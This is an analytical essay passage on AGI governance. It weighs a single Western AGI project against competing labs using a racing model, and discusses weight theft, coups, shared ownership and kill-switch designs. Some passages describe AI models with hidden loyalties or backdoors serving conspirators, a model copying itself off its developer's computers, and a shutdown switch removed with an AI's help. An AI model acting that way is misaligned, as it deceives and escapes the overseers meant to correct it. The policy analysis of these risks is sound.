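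In a smaller version Bostrom mentions, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags. This would spare most of the population, but it would miss any attacker who had never drawn attention. It would also let whoever wrote the list keep political opponents under constant watch.

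## A single Western AGI project

A government that controlled the only AGI project in the West could become dangerously powerful without watching anyone. In the usual version, the United States would merge its leading companies' AGI work or shut down all but the most advanced project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, considers nuclear analogies a bad guide to AI policy.

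In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. They are more certain that nobody should be confident a merger would be good.

### Why competing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument for fewer projects into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

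A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters much more than dropping precautions, which can never gain a team more than one point.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1. The rival could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the rival, while losing would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it would choose the lower safety level and win.

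The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6. To win, the rival would then need to go below 0.3, and winning at that level would be worth no more to it than losing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it has no reason to try. The leader finishes first with a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two best teams divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

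Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The table shows the chance of a disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions, but the order of the other two can reverse when enmity is low. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

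These results support a merger only if it does not make the remaining rivals more hostile. With µ still at 2, five companies that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.3 face a 31 per cent risk of disaster. Two national projects with an enmity of 1 face a 42 per cent risk, so replacing a commercial race with a hostile race between states could increase the danger even with fewer teams.

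The model also relies on simplifying assumptions. In it, precautions always slow development, one winner takes everything, anyone willing to wait can achieve complete safety, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers may underestimate the danger, and a monopoly could make that mistake even without competitive pressure.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could also slow a domestic race, and teams inside a merged project might still compete with one another. They therefore expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

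### How China might respond

A merger's effect on the race with China depends largely on the size of the American lead. Combining all Western computing power might increase that lead, which would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. In the two-team example, a merger that raised the leader's capability from 0.9 to 1.1 would widen the gap to 0.5, enough for complete safety.

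But China might merge its own projects in response. If that raised its capability from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap would shrink to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 60 per cent, worse than before either merger. Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up and try harder to steal American models. It might even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to keep up.

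A larger lead also helps only if the leader is willing to slow down to work on safety. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop halfway. The United States kept expanding its nuclear arsenal in the late 1940s while it had no nuclear rival.

Bad intelligence about rivals could also lead the project to rush. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had rushed because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate office to track Chinese AI and have no part in building AGI, so that it would have less reason to exaggerate the threat.

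The race model, in which information increases the danger, does not rule out this recommendation, because Armstrong and colleagues compared accurate knowledge with ignorance and did not consider false beliefs. If the leader in the two-team example thought its lead was 0.1 when it was really 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.2, though it could have won with 0.6. Better intelligence would help it avoid this mistake.

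### Slower progress as a cost or a purpose

A merged project might make slower progress than several competing companies. Hadshar and Davidson treat bureaucracy and reduced innovation mainly as ways the United States could lose some of its lead. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control may see the delay as the best reason to merge, because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that strict safety rules would delay AGI and thinks a government project should be prepared for the delay.

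The historical evidence leaves the size of the delay uncertain. The Manhattan Project moved fast, but it mostly started new work rather than merging established competitors. Nuclear fusion may be a closer comparison. Governments concentrated their money on tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine very hot gas with magnets, and progress was slow for decades. But fusion is hard whoever works on it, and governments may have concentrated their money because the machines had to be huge.

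Bureaucracy would slow safety research along with everything else. It would be better to test a model quickly and then wait before training a stronger one than to require approval for every small experiment. A Western delay would give the world more time only if China slowed down too. A Chinese model matched Mythos 5 at hacking after about five months, so a much longer pause could put a Chinese developer in the lead.

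### One large target for thieves

Stealing a model's weights would let a rival skip the cost of training it. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for security, and probably the help of American intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

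Suppose each of four companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 34 per cent. A merged project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed below that, but this may be harder than it sounds, because foreign spies who now divide their efforts between several companies would all concentrate on one project, and might attack before its defences were ready. Any successful theft would also give them the West's best model, while a theft from one of four companies might yield only the third best.

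Hadshar and Davidson add that some weaknesses grow with the size of a project, since a larger one has more employees a spy could bribe and more buildings a spy could enter. They think a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than China, which would have the skill to steal from the project and a stronger motive to do so.

The government could also secure several companies without merging them, either by protecting them itself or by setting strict standards. The RAND finding supports government help with security more than it supports a merger. Hadshar and Davidson admit that they are not security experts and that it might be feasible to protect one project but not several.

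### Power without competitors

Hadshar and Davidson base their verdict mainly on how a single project could weaken everyone else. Without competitors, it would not need to sell its best models and could keep them for itself. The rest of the world would have worse AI, and fewer outside experts would know enough to expose wrongdoing. A merged project would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could, leaving the government and the AI developer much less independent of each other.

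They worry most about a coup. An AI model might have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve its developer or a small group of conspirators. It could give subtly biased advice for years, or contain a backdoor that only the conspirators know how to use. Competing developers might notice something odd in each other's models, but in a single project, the people best placed to find a secret loyalty could be the ones who put it there.

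Democratic control of the original Manhattan Project was very limited. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. An AGI project could keep similar secrets. It might also be able to automate policing and military work, so a group planning a coup would need far fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate.

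Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to much more powerful systems, whoever controlled the first project might become the world's government in practice. A private company would be the least likely to get that far, because its government has an army and can monitor or seize the company. Only other countries might have similar power over a government's project, by threatening war or cutting off its chip supplies.

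Forethought nevertheless sees this as a reason to favour a government-led project, preferably one that several democracies control together. Company boards are not designed to govern a country, and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without consulting its allies. These concerns are reasonable, but they also weaken the case for a purely American project, since a president might ignore Congress in the same way.

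Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how they weigh disasters against each other. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 per cent, and they think regulation could control the worst effects of a Western race. A reader who expects an uncontrolled AI to destroy humanity unless the race stops could accept nearly all their evidence and still prefer the merger. They also allow that someone might design a single project that is safe from coups, though they have not seen a convincing plan.

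Hadshar and Davidson disagree with the argument that a merger will happen anyway, so it is better to start early and do it well. Higher training costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, for example, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. They think that how well one or several projects are set up matters more than the number of projects.

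### Full access and restricted access

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, objects to concentrating control of AI even among several companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed licences for developing the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety will allow the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot with filters.

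The people who hold the full model can do much more, including retraining it, studying its inner workings and using it to build the next model faster. Howard considers the gap between these people and everyone else "unsustainable" if AI becomes extremely powerful. In that case, he expects ambitious people to try to train their own models, steal existing ones, bribe or blackmail employees, or work their way into the organisation that controls the models. He also expects well-meaning founders to lose control to people who are better at seeking power.

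This objection is stronger against a single project than against the licences Howard had in mind, because customers could not switch to a competitor. But Howard's claim that restrictions will leave models in the hands of a few is in tension with his claim that it is impossible to stop them from spreading. Both could be true if stolen weights reached governments and criminals but not hospitals or small companies. If copies spread to nearly everyone, the power gap would close.

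Howard would prefer open models and rules about dangerous uses, such as safety checks before anyone connects AI to a chemical laboratory. He expects most people to use AI to create and protect things, so defenders would outnumber attackers. That may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and there is a backlog of unrepaired flaws that Claude found in open-source software.

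He also argues that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers use their models during testing and research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable model might copy itself off the developer's computers before training had finished. A rule that applied only to finished products would not cover this.

### Selling shares to the world

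In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a different way to share control. People, companies and governments worldwide could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would promise not to seize these companies, but would regulate them and could still block an unsafe model. Bostrom thinks the current situation already resembles this arrangement, and offers the proposal partly as a reason to resist nationalisation.

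An American state project would exclude about 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Bostrom compares this with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a state project, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Share ownership around the world is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and taxes on the profits would spread the money further.

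This comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. The numbers are only illustrative, and he would ideally spread the votes widely too, but who has control would depend heavily on the details. If 1 per cent of shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. As Bostrom concedes, poor people would have almost no say under either system unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

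Foreign ownership might also make racing less dangerous. Investors in China would gain if an American company succeeded, which would lower *e* in the race model. With two teams, known capabilities and µ at 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42 to 23 per cent. The real effect would probably be much smaller. A government that fears for its security may not care much about dividends, and Bostrom does not expect shares to persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects at present.

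Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If the government gave one company an exclusive licence, its shareholders might come from anywhere, but customers would still face a monopoly. Open investment is therefore an alternative to state ownership, but it is an alternative to a single project only if more than one company can build AGI.

The government's promise not to seize the company is another weak point, because the temptation to break it would grow with the company's profits and military value. Bostrom proposes keeping some data centres abroad and encouraging influential people to invest, which would give them a reason to oppose a seizure. These measures seem useful against an ordinary government that wants more tax revenue, but they would be less reliable in a war, or if voters blamed the company for taking their jobs.

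### What could bind the project

If a single project went ahead anyway, limiting it to training and safety-testing the basic models could preserve some competition. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would get lower prices and more varied products. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that such a policy would be easy to reverse, because the project could survive without it.

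Bell had to license its patents because a court could punish it. A court might have much less influence over a project the army depended on. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues that, in ordinary purchasing, a government with only one capable AI supplier would have no leverage over that supplier.

The resellers would be more secure if they kept copies of the weights on their own computers, since the project could then refuse them new models but not take back the old ones. Each copy would give thieves another target, however. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise for a world in which the leading company still has competitors. It would have to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.)

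If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be about a year behind. If AI took over AI research and growth reached a thousandfold a year, they would be only four months behind, but the leader might do far more in those four months than it could now do in a year. A limit that seems strict today could therefore allow the leader a decisive lead later.

Bostrom describes a way to give other countries a physical veto. Each country would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the project's data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the project. This would prevent any single country from sabotaging the project and the United States from keeping it running alone.

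A shutdown switch would be harder to ignore than a promise, but the host country would still have the machines on its territory. Its engineers might remove the switch, perhaps with the AI's help, or copy the weights to a data centre without one. Splitting an encryption key for the weights among several countries would have a similar weakness, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model. Foreign inspectors on site and tamper-resistant chips would make cheating slower and easier to notice. Six countries would also have to agree to shut the project down, and some of them might fear losing access to its models.

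Legal limits are simpler to write. Hadshar and Davidson mention restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Such limits would be easier to enforce while the project still needed Congress for money, the public for staff and private companies for electricity and chips, and harder as AI did more of the work. Congress would therefore do better to keep the money, power supply and chip factories outside the project from the beginning, while it could still insist on this.

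Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to create an American government project, but proposes seven safety features for one:

- urgent reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protection for whistleblowers
- rules for pausing
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and a separate team that estimates risk
- an office for tracking rivals and planning for crises
- research on verifying international agreements
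- limits on the use of AI to automate AI research

The rules for pausing are unusually strong. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that this was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for models far beyond today's, so the project would probably have to pause.

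Congress would give the board its legal powers. One possible model is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, while the AGI board could forbid a training run, which would constrain project managers who wanted to hurry.

The board would be much less useful against a president who wanted to misuse a model that worked perfectly, because it would judge technical safety and have no say over how the government used AI against foreign rivals or anyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the general danger of concentrated power outside the scope of these proposals, but does want a plan for stopping a coup by people inside the project, which might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. If the president or the army supported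 the coup, the plan would depend on the coup's own supporters to stop it.

Under a single project, a researcher who lost access after reporting wrongdoing would have no competitor to join, as under the nuclear monopoly. Protected appeals to a court or to members of Congress from both parties would help if the judges and members had the clearance and technical advice to understand the complaint.

Control by several governments would make a coup harder, because the others could object if one became authoritarian. Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding duty to renegotiate it after a set number of years. A project that had become extremely powerful might refuse to renegotiate. The deadline would be easier to enforce if the keys to the project's data centres expired on the same day, so that the project needed a new agreement to keep running.
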